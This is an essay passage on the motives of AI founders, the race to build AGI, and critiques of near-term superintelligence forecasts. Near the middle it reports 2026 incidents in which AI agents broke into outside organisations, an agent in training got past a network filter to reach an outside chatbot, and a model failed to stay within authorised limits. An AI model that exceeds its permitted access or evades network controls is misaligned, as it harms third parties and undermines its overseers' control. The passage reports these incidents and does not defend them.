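In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) set a deadline of 2010, and preferably 2005, for building a self-improving AI. At the existing rate of progress, he expected AI around 2020 but nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, around 2010. He expected nanotechnological weapons to destroy the world if nobody intervened, so he thought AI had to arrive about ten years sooner.

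He defined success as the existence of at least one superhuman mind with enough power to prevent a catastrophe, which comes close to what safety researchers now call a pivotal act. To get there sooner, he wanted to start an AI industry, beginning with tools that help programmers write and debug software. He told supporters to be ready to fight AI regulation, and to evade it if it passed. If the laws were bad enough, he thought the project might have to move to Australia or, if necessary, China. He did not think humanity could "afford to be picky, at all" about what kind of singularity it got.

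Money is a poor explanation for what Yudkowsky said and did. He thought that about $100,000 would be enough to begin, and he hoped someone else would run the institute. A desire for prestige explains more, since he wanted to design the mind himself and hoped to become for AI what Eric Drexler was for nanotechnology. But he also published a passage about evading regulation, which someone concerned mainly with his reputation would have left out.

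Sixteen years after the date he feared, nobody has built the weapons. He had tried to hurry one technology because of a premature forecast about another, with little regard for whether the one he was hurrying would be safe. By his present views, he would probably have killed everyone if he had succeeded in 2005.

Yudkowsky's institute first dropped the open-source plan in favour of a private research team, then turned to safety, and now campaigns for a halt. This reversal is fairly good evidence that he was sincere, because he had said he intended to spend his life carrying out the plan. He also gave up much less than a laboratory would in a similar reversal today. He had no working system, customers or investors to lose, and warning about AI has brought him more influence than trying to build it did.

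### OpenAI and the fear of DeepMind

By 2015 the competitor to beat was Google, which had bought the AI laboratory DeepMind the year before. On 25 May that year, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages released through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI's replies to it.

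In his email, Altman stated the first premise of the argument for building first and assumed the third. He did not explain why Google would do badly or why his own group would do better, and he hardly needed to, because Musk already feared DeepMind. This limits what the email proves about Altman, since an ambitious person with no strong views about safety could have written the same thing to win a very rich man's support.

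A month later, Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Five people would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Parts of the plan suggest real concern about safety. Researchers' financial rewards would not depend on what they built, and the board would have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. But Altman's remedy for one company having too much power was to give that power to five people he had picked. He also suggested waiting to publish a letter about regulation until the project was under way.

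OpenAI's name and early publicity emphasised openness. In January 2016, someone warned Musk that giving away AI research could make the world less safe. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied to Musk and the others that they should become less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that "open" meant that everyone should benefit, and that sharing the science was the right strategy for the time being, at least for recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". The founders were partly open about this plan. Two months later Greg Brockman, another founder, drafted a reply to *Wired* magazine that said it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately, but left out the part about recruitment.

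The fear of DeepMind seems to have been genuine. Musk wrote in February 2016 that the company was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* describes Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, as a huge theme of the lawsuit documents, and quotes a line giving a "very low probability of a good future if someone doesn't slow Demis down".

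Musk also told his colleagues that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". This is sensible advice for most businesses, which waste some money if they overestimate a competitor, but in a race to build something dangerous it makes everybody hurry. Musk thought DeepMind's chance of building what he called "a deep mind" would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years. Sutskever replied that nobody could build AI yet because key ideas were missing.

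In Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google* (2025), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo says that DeepMind's Hassabis also intended to reach AGI before everyone else and use the lead to make it safe. He says OpenAI's founders ruined the plan because they feared Hassabis would become a dictator. Kokotajlo was not there in 2015 and cites the same emails, so his account adds little independent evidence. But if he is right about Hassabis's plan, OpenAI's founders used up the time Hassabis had hoped to spend on safety.

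Before OpenAI's launch, Musk urged his partners to announce $1 billion in funding and promised to cover whatever others did not give. According to the figures OpenAI gave in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from everyone else, together roughly 14 per cent of the announced sum. Musk did not keep the promise as he had made it, though he had set no timetable and left the board in 2018, and the figures come from his opponent in court.

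### The struggle for control

In 2017 OpenAI's leaders realised how much computing power they would need. In emails that OpenAI (2024) published during the lawsuit, Sutskever predicted that AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware. He thought that, with the right algorithm, an experiment would have a real chance of "waking up to AGI" in as little as four years, and that finding the algorithm would take another two to four. He wrote that the company should "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage" because with enough money it could set the conditions under which AGI was created. Twenty months earlier, Brockman had hoped to enter the field as a "neutral group" so that humanity would win rather than any one company.

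The founders agreed with Musk that they needed a for-profit company. By OpenAI's account, he then demanded a majority of the shares, complete control and the post of chief executive. Sutskever and Brockman refused. In a message reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman*, they reminded him that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared his worry that Hassabis might create one, but thought it would be foolish to design a company that would let Musk create one. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes their warning that he could end up with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI".

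In the same message, they also told Altman that they hadn't been able to trust him fully, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that Altman admitted to Shivon Zilis, an adviser close to Musk, that he had lost a lot of trust in Sutskever and Brockman. Musk called their message "the final straw" and told the group either to leave and start something of their own or to continue as a nonprofit.

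This is some of the best evidence in the collection that the fear of concentrated power was sincere, because Sutskever and Brockman risked losing their richest supporter. They also stood to gain, since any shares and control that Musk did not get would go to other people. In a private journal that came out in the lawsuit, Brockman asked himself that year what would take him to $1 billion. OpenAI has complained that Musk's lawyers quoted the journal selectively, but the entry still makes it hard to believe that money played no part.

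The structure they chose faced its hardest test in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman and said he had not been consistently candid. Almost all of OpenAI's staff, many of whom would soon be able to sell shares they owned, threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The board had the legal power to put the mission ahead of money, but could not use it without destroying the company.

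### The charter and the lawsuit

In April 2018, two months after Musk left, OpenAI published a charter. OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". No other leading laboratory had made a promise that went so directly against its commercial interest.

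The promise has a flaw that matters more the more evenly matched the companies are. If three equally good companies share a 75 per cent chance of building AGI within two years, each has a 25 per cent chance, so none of them meets the condition and all three keep racing. The condition would be met only once one company was far ahead, when its rivals' withdrawal would do the least to slow the race. OpenAI also judges for itself whether a rival shares its values. There is no public sign that it has ever applied the promise.

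Other early limits have weakened. In 2019 OpenAI created a company, controlled by the nonprofit, with a cap on investors' profits. In October 2025 it replaced this with a more ordinary for-profit company, in which the nonprofit received a 26 per cent stake. OpenAI says it could not otherwise raise enough money. That is plausible, and Musk himself had told OpenAI that it needed billions of dollars a year. But the need for money fits both a charitable and a cynical reading of OpenAI's motives, because anyone who wanted to lead the field would need it, whatever their purpose.

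Musk sued in February 2024, arguing that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity he had helped fund. He wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the restructuring. On 18 May 2026, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The cut-off dates for his three claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

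The jury did not decide whether OpenAI kept to its mission. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026) explains that jurors, following the instructions on the verdict form, skipped that question after finding that the claims were filed too late. The judge also kept the danger of human extinction out of the trial. The lawsuit therefore contributes to the dispute about motives mainly through the private documents it made public.

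The case continues because Musk and xAI are still pursuing claims that OpenAI and Microsoft restricted competition, and OpenAI has claims against Musk and xAI. The judge has expressed doubt about the competition claims because competition in AI is so fierce, and on 1 July she appointed a mediator. Musk has said he will appeal against the May verdict, but Mondaq reports that he had not filed a notice of appeal by mid-August. xAI has already appealed in a separate dispute about trade secrets.

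### Anthropic's reasons

Dario Amodei helped lead the OpenAI team that built the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. He and several colleagues left to found Anthropic in 2021. He has said in interviews that the group believed models would keep improving as companies trained them with more computing power, and that making them safe would require something more. He has also said that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people one trusts and pursue one's own. Anthropic's founders, like OpenAI's, did not trust the leaders of the laboratory that was then ahead.

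In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that nobody knew how to make very capable AI reliably behave well, and that some dangers appear only in models near the frontier, so it had to build such models to study them. It also said that if safety turned out to be nearly impossible, it would gather the evidence and warn others. Anthropic came closer than most laboratories to stating what would change its mind, but it did not say which results would be enough.

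Amodei later gave another reason to stay ahead. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed that a coalition of democracies use its control of advanced chips to gain a lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Because the feared rival was now an authoritarian government, this reason for hurrying would remain even if every American laboratory became careful. It also makes losing the race look worse, and in simple models of a race, competitors take more risks when losing looks worse.

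Anthropic's conduct has been mixed. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic probably gave up a chance at the fame that ChatGPT brought OpenAI. In 2025 it stopped selling to companies under Chinese control, which an executive said would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. But that July, *Wired* published a message in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states, although this would probably enrich dictators. He wrote that never letting a bad person benefit was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

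A simple desire for wealth does not explain well why Anthropic delayed releasing Claude. Its co-founders have also promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, though most of the giving has yet to happen, and someone with $10 billion would still keep $2 billion. A desire for influence is harder to rule out, because Anthropic's plan to shape laws and set an example depends on having it.

### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

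In March 2023, Musk founded xAI and signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. He later said he would prefer a pause but thought it unrealistic. Signing required no sacrifice from him, and a pause would have given his new company half a year to catch up. When a lawyer asked him at the trial whether xAI had used OpenAI's models to train its own, he answered "Partly". Musk had warned since 2015 against letting one person control AGI, yet he controls xAI. A wish to be in charge fits this and his 2017 demands better than a fear of concentrated power does.

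Sutskever voted to remove Altman in 2023, regretted it within days and left OpenAI in May 2024. The next month he and two partners founded Safe Superintelligence, which said it would build only a safe superintelligence because other products would distract it. The plan means giving up years of sales, but investors valued the company at $32 billion by April 2025, so its founders have hardly had to sacrifice wealth for principle. Outsiders also cannot test the company's models, because it has no products.

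### Whether safety-minded founders sped up the race

Critics of these founders, some of whom share their fears about AI, argue that the founders created much of the race they say they cannot stop. The best evidence concerns GPT-3. According to the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, to allow time to make them safe. He wanted to train GPT-3 on 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips, when most researchers thought a few dozen was a lot. He and his colleagues also published the "scaling laws", which showed how reliably models improved as they got larger.

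GPT-3 led DeepMind to put more resources into language models. Researchers at Google and Meta asked their bosses to do the same, but Hao reports that the bosses mostly refused until ChatGPT's success alarmed them. A Chinese researcher told her that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for such an expensive technology without a clear idea of its use. If Hao's account is right, the claim that someone else would have built it anyway was false for at least a few years.

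Defenders can reply that it would not have stayed false for long. Google had already invented and published the transformer, the design behind GPT-3. Outsiders estimated that training GPT-3 cost about $5 million. If software progress cuts the computing power needed by two-thirds each year, as one estimate suggests, training the same model four years later would have cost about $60,000, which a university department could afford. The boom caused some of that progress, so the real delay might have been longer. Even so, a handful of researchers probably could not have prevented large language models altogether.

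Defenders also point out that safety researchers need capable models to study. For example, as part of their work on alignment, Paul Christiano, Amodei and others developed a way to train models using people's judgements of the models' answers. The method also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell. Christiano has argued that this did little harm, because companies would soon have found another way to make their models useful.

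How much harm the early acceleration did depends on how much safety research people would have done in the lost time. Suppose that 100 people worked on AI safety before the boom and 1,000 during it. Starting the boom three years early then loses 300 researcher-years of safety work, while competition that shortens the boom from six years to four loses 2,000. The numbers are invented, but safety research did grow a great deal after ChatGPT, so the founders' present conduct may matter more than whether they started the race. Anthropic now plays a large part in the race, since it is one of the leaders and its progress has sped up.

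Safety-minded founders therefore probably brought the boom forward, as critics say, though it would probably have come anyway, as defenders say. That still does not justify building first, because the benefits of joining must exceed the harm. Delaying the release of one model for some months is a small benefit compared with the harm of helping to start a race among the largest companies in the world.

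### Promises and pauses in 2026

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too dangerous for the safeguards it had. In February 2026, it rewrote its scaling policy and dropped the promise. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The new position follows from the argument for building first, since a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one overtake it. But that argument applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. A cynic would say that the company made the promise when it required no sacrifice and dropped it when it looked likely to require one. Anthropic's defenders would say that it had hoped rivals and governments would adopt similar rules, and that it changed its mind when they didn't. The timing fits both explanations. Either way, the promise now has little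 force if laboratories rarely lead by more than a few months.

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. At the end of August, it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

OpenAI halted more of its work. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Six days after that run began, OpenAI started to release a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. On 20 September an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would suspend all other tool-based training and use of its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably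 stayed within its authorised limits, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Reuters relayed.

OpenAI would probably have cancelled its flagship release even if its concern for safety were insincere. A model that attacks strangers' computers is a bad product and likely to draw lawsuits, and the company was already under investigation by the Federal Trade Commission and a senator. The cancellation therefore raises the odds that its concern is sincere by much less than thirtyfold. It also did not obviously frighten investors. The day after the news, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

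Whatever OpenAI's motive, the pauses weaken the claim that no company can stop while its competitors continue. OpenAI survived holding back its best models while Anthropic was releasing new ones. But the pauses lasted only a few weeks, and a year would be a much harder test.

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower progress. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside the laboratories, then having the industry coordinate its pace, then having countries cooperate. He committed Anthropic to the first step without waiting for others. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to do the same, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together, and noted that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

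Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Amodei had not promised to slow down alone, so the release was not quite hypocritical. But evaluators do little to slow a company down, and the two steps that would slow it require other people to agree. A company could also support a common limit out of self-interest, either to keep its lead or to gain time to catch up.

Anthropic let METR study its research, but removed much of the evidence from the published version and ended one of METR's checks midway.

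At the end of September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord at the White House in which they promised internal controls, outside auditors and a safety committee on each board. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable. President Trump also signed it. Three days earlier, he had said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

A laboratory that wants a slower race could publish the exact limit on its own training that it would accept if named rivals accepted the same limit, and say how inspectors should check compliance. A founder who was only pretending to want a slower race would hesitate to make that offer, because the rivals might accept it.

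## Whether the forecasts serve the people who make them

A company that needs billions of dollars to build superintelligence has an obvious reason to say it is near. Critics of the singularity movement disagree about how the forecast serves the people who make it. Some think it comforts them as a religion would, some that it wins them money and power, and some that it continues the ideology of eugenics. Any of these could be true even if the forecast is right about the date.

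### The comparison with religion

In Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), a character calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds", after the Christian belief that God will lift the faithful to heaven. The phrase is an insult, but in the novel the nerds turn out to be right. The SF Encyclopedia quotes it to sum up what people usually expect of the singularity, transcendence without the mysticism. An essay in the Kenyon Review draws the parallel in more detail, describing Kurzweil as the prophet of a future in which an all-knowing intelligence spreads through the universe and each person's consciousness survives death.

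The science journalist John Horgan has made this comparison since 2008, when he dismissed the singularity in an engineering magazine as an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy. A year later he called it "an apocalyptic cult masquerading as science", in a passage that Scientific American quotes. His evidence, however, concerns scientific progress. Horgan (2025) recalls in *The Singularity Cult* that he debated Kurzweil at the 2008 Singularity Summit, where Kurzweil showed slide after slide of accelerating technology. Horgan answered that researchers had made little or no headway against cancer or schizophrenia and did not know how brains produce minds. He says there have been no breakthroughs against cancer or mental illness since. That is too harsh on cancer research, since newer immunotherapy drugs keep many people with advanced melanoma alive for years. But he is right that fast progress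 in computing does not guarantee fast progress in biology, and this is true whether or not the singularity movement resembles a religion.

Kurzweil answers the charge of faith by pointing to his data. Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics, challenges that data in his book *More Everything Forever* (2025). One chapter, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), which shares its title with Amodei's essay, describes Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", an exponential trend that supposedly makes the singularity inevitable. According to Karpf, in *Book Review*, Becker replies that innovation only seems to accelerate exponentially, because people remember recent inventions in much more detail than old ones. Suppose inventions arrive at a constant rate, but people remember ten from the past decade, ten from the 90 years before that and ten from the 900 years before that. A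 chart of remembered inventions would show the pace rising about tenfold at each step, and people in 1700 could have drawn the same chart about their own time.

This is a good objection to Kurzweil's charts of history as a whole, but it does not work against records that engineers made at the time, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the computing power needed to train a model. Karpf reports a different argument against those, which is that all exponential trends end. Kurzweil accepts that each technology reaches a limit but says that people then invent another to replace it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. That has happened several times in computing, but nothing guarantees that it will keep happening.

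Kurzweil also has a personal reason to want the singularity soon. Becker traces Kurzweil's philosophy to his father's early death. Kurzweil was 77 when Horgan wrote about him in October 2025, and he would be 97 in 2045, the year he predicts for the singularity. This personal stake is a reason to check his dates carefully, but Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that forecasters in general predict human-level AI will arrive just in time to save them.

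In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport makes the charge against Yudkowsky. He complains that Yudkowsky, in a long interview about his 2025 book, explained why superintelligence would be dangerous but never how anyone would build it. Newport compares this to a scientist lecturing on fences for cloned Tyrannosaurs without first showing that anyone can clone one. His impression, for which he gives no evidence, is that Yudkowsky's circle spent so many years asking what would happen if superintelligence arrived that, after ChatGPT, they began to assume that it would.

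In a comment on the essay, a safety researcher who also doubts that language models lead to superintelligence accepted its analogy to cloning a Tyrannosaur but changed the details. The researcher argued that if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on the cloning, and the sceptics among them expected it to take 15 years instead of five, somebody ought to be designing fences. People don't need to be certain a danger will come to prepare for it, but anyone who gives a near date needs a reason, and Newport is entitled to ask for it.

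A fairer test of faith is how people respond when the evidence goes against them. Kurzweil has kept his dates for decades and scored his own predictions far more generously than independent graders did, so the comparison to faith fits him fairly well. It fits Kokotajlo and his colleagues badly, since they have moved their dates both later and earlier within two years.

### Money and power

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks the forecast is "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power". He argued in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025) that people who warn of a catastrophe while building what might cause it make themselves indispensable. They can then ask for huge investments and the freedom to act as they choose.

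Much of O'Sullivan's evidence is about money. Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and some estimates valued the company at $500 billion, although it had not shown that it could cover its costs. He argues that ordinary measures of a business stop mattering to investors who think it is building humanity's last invention. He also cites the failed attempt to dismiss Altman in 2023, when Microsoft offered to hire him and any staff who followed, and concludes that "it was about profit". The episode shows that investors and employees could defeat a board that stood in their way, but not that they disbelieved the forecast. Someone who expected OpenAI to build superintelligence soon would have had even more reason to hold on to its shares.

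O'Sullivan finds the usual dates suspiciously convenient because AGI that is five to twenty years away is close enough to justify spending now but too far off for anyone to be held accountable for the prediction. This criticism fits many older forecasts well, but it is less convincing for a forecast of 2027, which will be tested very soon, although the forecaster could still name a later year, as Musk did.

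O'Sullivan also argues that the forecast diverts governments from harm that AI already does, for example to warehouse workers whose handheld devices monitor their bathroom breaks. He cites President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which imposed its strongest duties on developers of the largest models, and Britain's creation of a taskforce focused on extreme risks. But those duties fell on the companies that the forecast supposedly serves, and President Trump had revoked the order eleven months before the essay appeared. O'Sullivan does not measure how much attention present harms would have received without the forecast.

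Becker argues that the distant future gives tech businesses a moral excuse. He blames longtermism, the view that our effects on the long-term future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Publishers Weekly gives his example of a think tank on space propulsion, whose funders can say that it does more good than a charity if it might help more people in the future than are alive today. Horgan reports that Becker also plays audiences a clip in which Altman says that addressing climate change will not be very difficult once there is a powerful superintelligence. This forecast plainly helps Altman because it excuses the energy his data centres use now, but the excuse depends on superintelligence coming in time to help.

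### The TESCREAL thesis

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the forecast to a group of ideologies they call TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism (using technology to enhance human beings), Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (a hope of spreading new kinds of mind through space), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In a 2024 paper, they argue that these ideologies drive the race to build AGI and descend from the eugenics movement, which tried to improve humanity's inherited traits by controlling who had children.

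In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, according to Jaiswal (2025), Gebru and Torres drew on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting about who funds whom and histories of eugenics. They connect today's groups to eugenics through transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists first developed. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was a president of Britain's Eugenics Society. As present-day evidence, they cite the many people who belong to several of the groups, offensive remarks by some of them and a widespread preoccupation with IQ. They also cite tens of billions of dollars from current and former billionaires, including Musk, Peter Thiel and Sam Bankman-Fried.

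Some of these links are beyond dispute. The word "singularitarian", for example, came out of Extropianism. But a summary of the paper by Globaia dates the word "transhumanism" to 1957 and the movement to the late 1980s, so the word's meaning could have changed in the three decades between. People can also use an idea without sharing the purposes of those who first had it. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also developed the statistical methods of correlation and regression, and researchers don't reject those methods because of him.

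Ozy Brennan concedes in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* that the label captures a real similarity. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet both assume that human minds aren't unique and that AI will shape the whole future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem very alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections. But Brennan thinks it is a mistake to treat everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all. For example, an effective altruist may worry about AI and have no interest in human enhancement.

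Other critics agree. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says he has never met a cosmist, though he is said to be great friends with them. The philosopher Seth Lazar calls the thesis "highly polemical" and says it leaves out other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that whether something is polemical depends on the reader. Gebru and Torres say in the paper that not everyone who works on AGI shares these worldviews, so the complaint about lumping people together applies better to Torres's popular articles.

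One of Gebru and Torres's arguments would be serious even without any link to eugenics. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what it is for. If a company builds a system that is meant to do anything, Gebru and Torres argue, nobody can design tests that cover all its uses, so nobody can show that it is safe. This is an argument against building AGI, but it has no bearing on how soon someone could build it. Brennan thinks the real dispute is factual, because whether people worry about AI or about something else, such as the climate, depends on whether they expect AI to threaten human survival within 30 years.

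### What a motive proves

Suppose someone gives a company's forecast a 20 per cent chance of being right before hearing the company's opinion. If the company would announce the same date whatever its evidence showed, the announcement is not evidence and the chance should stay at 20 per cent. If the company would be three times as likely to announce the date when the forecast was right as when it was wrong, the chance should rise to 43 per cent. A motive to exaggerate is therefore a reason to move from 43 back towards 20, but not below it. Critics who treat an exposed motive as a refutation go below 20 by mistake. O'Sullivan mostly avoids this, since he writes that his argument does not depend on whether AGI arrives.

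The discount applies only to claims that people have to take on trust. A company has a great deal to gain from announcing a high score on a public benchmark, but that hardly matters if the model has been released, because outsiders can run the same test and compare the results. Anthropic's statement that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as they used to is based on internal records that the public cannot see. It may well be true, but a careful reader should believe it less firmly than a score that others have reproduced. Readers also have to take on trust much of the case that AI has sped up Anthropic's research, because the company redacted the evidence.

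Outside checking does not fully remove the problem, because a company chooses which results to release. If it gives its model 20 hard problems and announces only the three it solved, the announcements can all be true and still give a false impression of what the model can do. Forecasts are also hard to check, because nobody can confirm a predicted date until it comes. Until then, a forecaster can publish the data and the forecasting model behind the date, so that readers can judge the reasoning without having to trust the forecaster.

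### Disinterested forecasters and interested sceptics

If self-interest explained the near dates, people with no stake in the companies should give later ones, and many do. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put AGI around 2050, if it comes this century. But people without a financial interest can still be wrong for other reasons. The superforecasters of 2022 also had little to gain, and they badly underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks.

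Some insiders have acted against their own interests. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Such decisions are strong evidence that people believe their own forecasts, but only weak evidence that the forecasts are accurate. Hinton was presumably just as sincere when he predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete, which has not happened so far. People who think superintelligence is near are also more likely to join an AI laboratory, and those inside who think it is far off have no reason to resign over it.

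Amodei and Altman have both asked for limits on their own industry, which seems to go against their commercial interests. Critics answer that their warnings are also advertisements, because a company that calls its AI dangerously powerful is telling investors that it is powerful. Rules can also help established companies. A licence that costs $20 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue from a company with $20 billion in sales, but could bankrupt a start-up. El Louadi (2025) argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that the leading firms present themselves as the only credible guardians of safety and so escape antitrust and privacy rules.

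This answer is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test. O'Sullivan says the companies' story is an argument for minimal regulation, while El Louadi says it lets them capture the regulators. If opposing rules and requesting them both count as proof of self-interest, then nothing a company does about regulation could count against the charge. Asking whom a particular rule would burden would be more informative. A ceiling on the size of training runs would restrict the largest companies but not start-ups, so a large company that asks for one is harder to accuse of shutting out competitors.

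Sceptics have interests as well. LeCun left Meta to start a company that builds the kind of system he prefers to language models, and he would gain if investors came to see language models as a dead end. Newport had already argued in public that AI progress was stalling when he wrote that the best coding models struggled to produce much beyond simple demonstrations, a judgement that has not held up. Torres has changed sides. They told Sirius, in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, that they published a critique of transhumanism early in their career. They later became a longtermist, and then decided that longtermism was deeply harmful. Brennan's defence of effective altruists appeared in a magazine with ties to effective altruism. The opinions of all four deserve the same discount, but their interests and histories don't weaken any argument that readers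 can check for themselves.

### How a forecast could help fulfil itself

Suppose that building AGI takes 1,000 units of research and the world does 50 a year, so AGI is 20 years away. A famous forecaster wrongly announces that it is five years away. Investors believe the forecast and rivals hurry to compete, so research rises to 200 units a year and AGI arrives in five years. The forecast was wrong at first but came true because people believed it. If the rush is wasteful and research only doubles, to 100 units a year, AGI takes ten years. The forecast is then off by five years but has still brought AGI forward by ten.

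The process starts when belief attracts money. O'Sullivan infers this from Microsoft's investment, but Microsoft also got technology it could sell. Safe Superintelligence is better evidence because it had no product to sell. Its investors must have been paying for its founders' reputation and the hope of superintelligence.

Belief in the forecasts also sometimes attracts rivals. OpenAI's founders started their company partly because they feared that DeepMind would get to AGI first. Large companies seem harder to move with a prediction. By Karen Hao's account, the success of ChatGPT moved Google and Meta after years of forecasts had failed to. Governments may respond to the forecasts too. The AI Now Institute says in *The AGI Mythology* that talk of AGI adds "a veneer of inevitability", since it implies that if one company doesn't build it, another will. The institute also says that the Biden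 and Trump administrations both used the state's powers to push American AI firms ahead, though they might have done so for ordinary economic reasons, without expecting superintelligence.

There is much better evidence that money speeds up development, because companies improve their models partly by buying more chips and hiring more researchers. Even El Louadi, who considers superintelligence speculative, insists that companies have used enormous resources to make progress. He thinks the returns are collapsing, and notes that yearly gains on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose almost fivefold. But the maximum score is 100, so gains have to shrink as models approach it. If progress depends on spending, as he says, a forecast that raises spending will bring the next advances sooner.

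Faster progress then makes the forecast look better, which can attract still more money. Many people moved their forecast dates earlier after METR's assessment of Anthropic, but it is too soon to know whether this has changed anyone's investments.

Forecasts can also hinder what they predict. O'Sullivan argues that money for AGI takes funds and researchers away from other approaches to AI. If LeCun is right that language models cannot become superintelligent, a rush to build bigger ones could delay the discovery of something that can. Funding can also dry up when forecasts disappoint, as it did for years after the expert systems of the 1980s, programs built from hand-written rules, failed to do what their promoters claimed. And a forecast that frightens people enough may persuade them to prevent what it describes. Kokotajlo's colleagues allow for this in their forecast of a superhuman AI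 researcher in 2027, which assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much.
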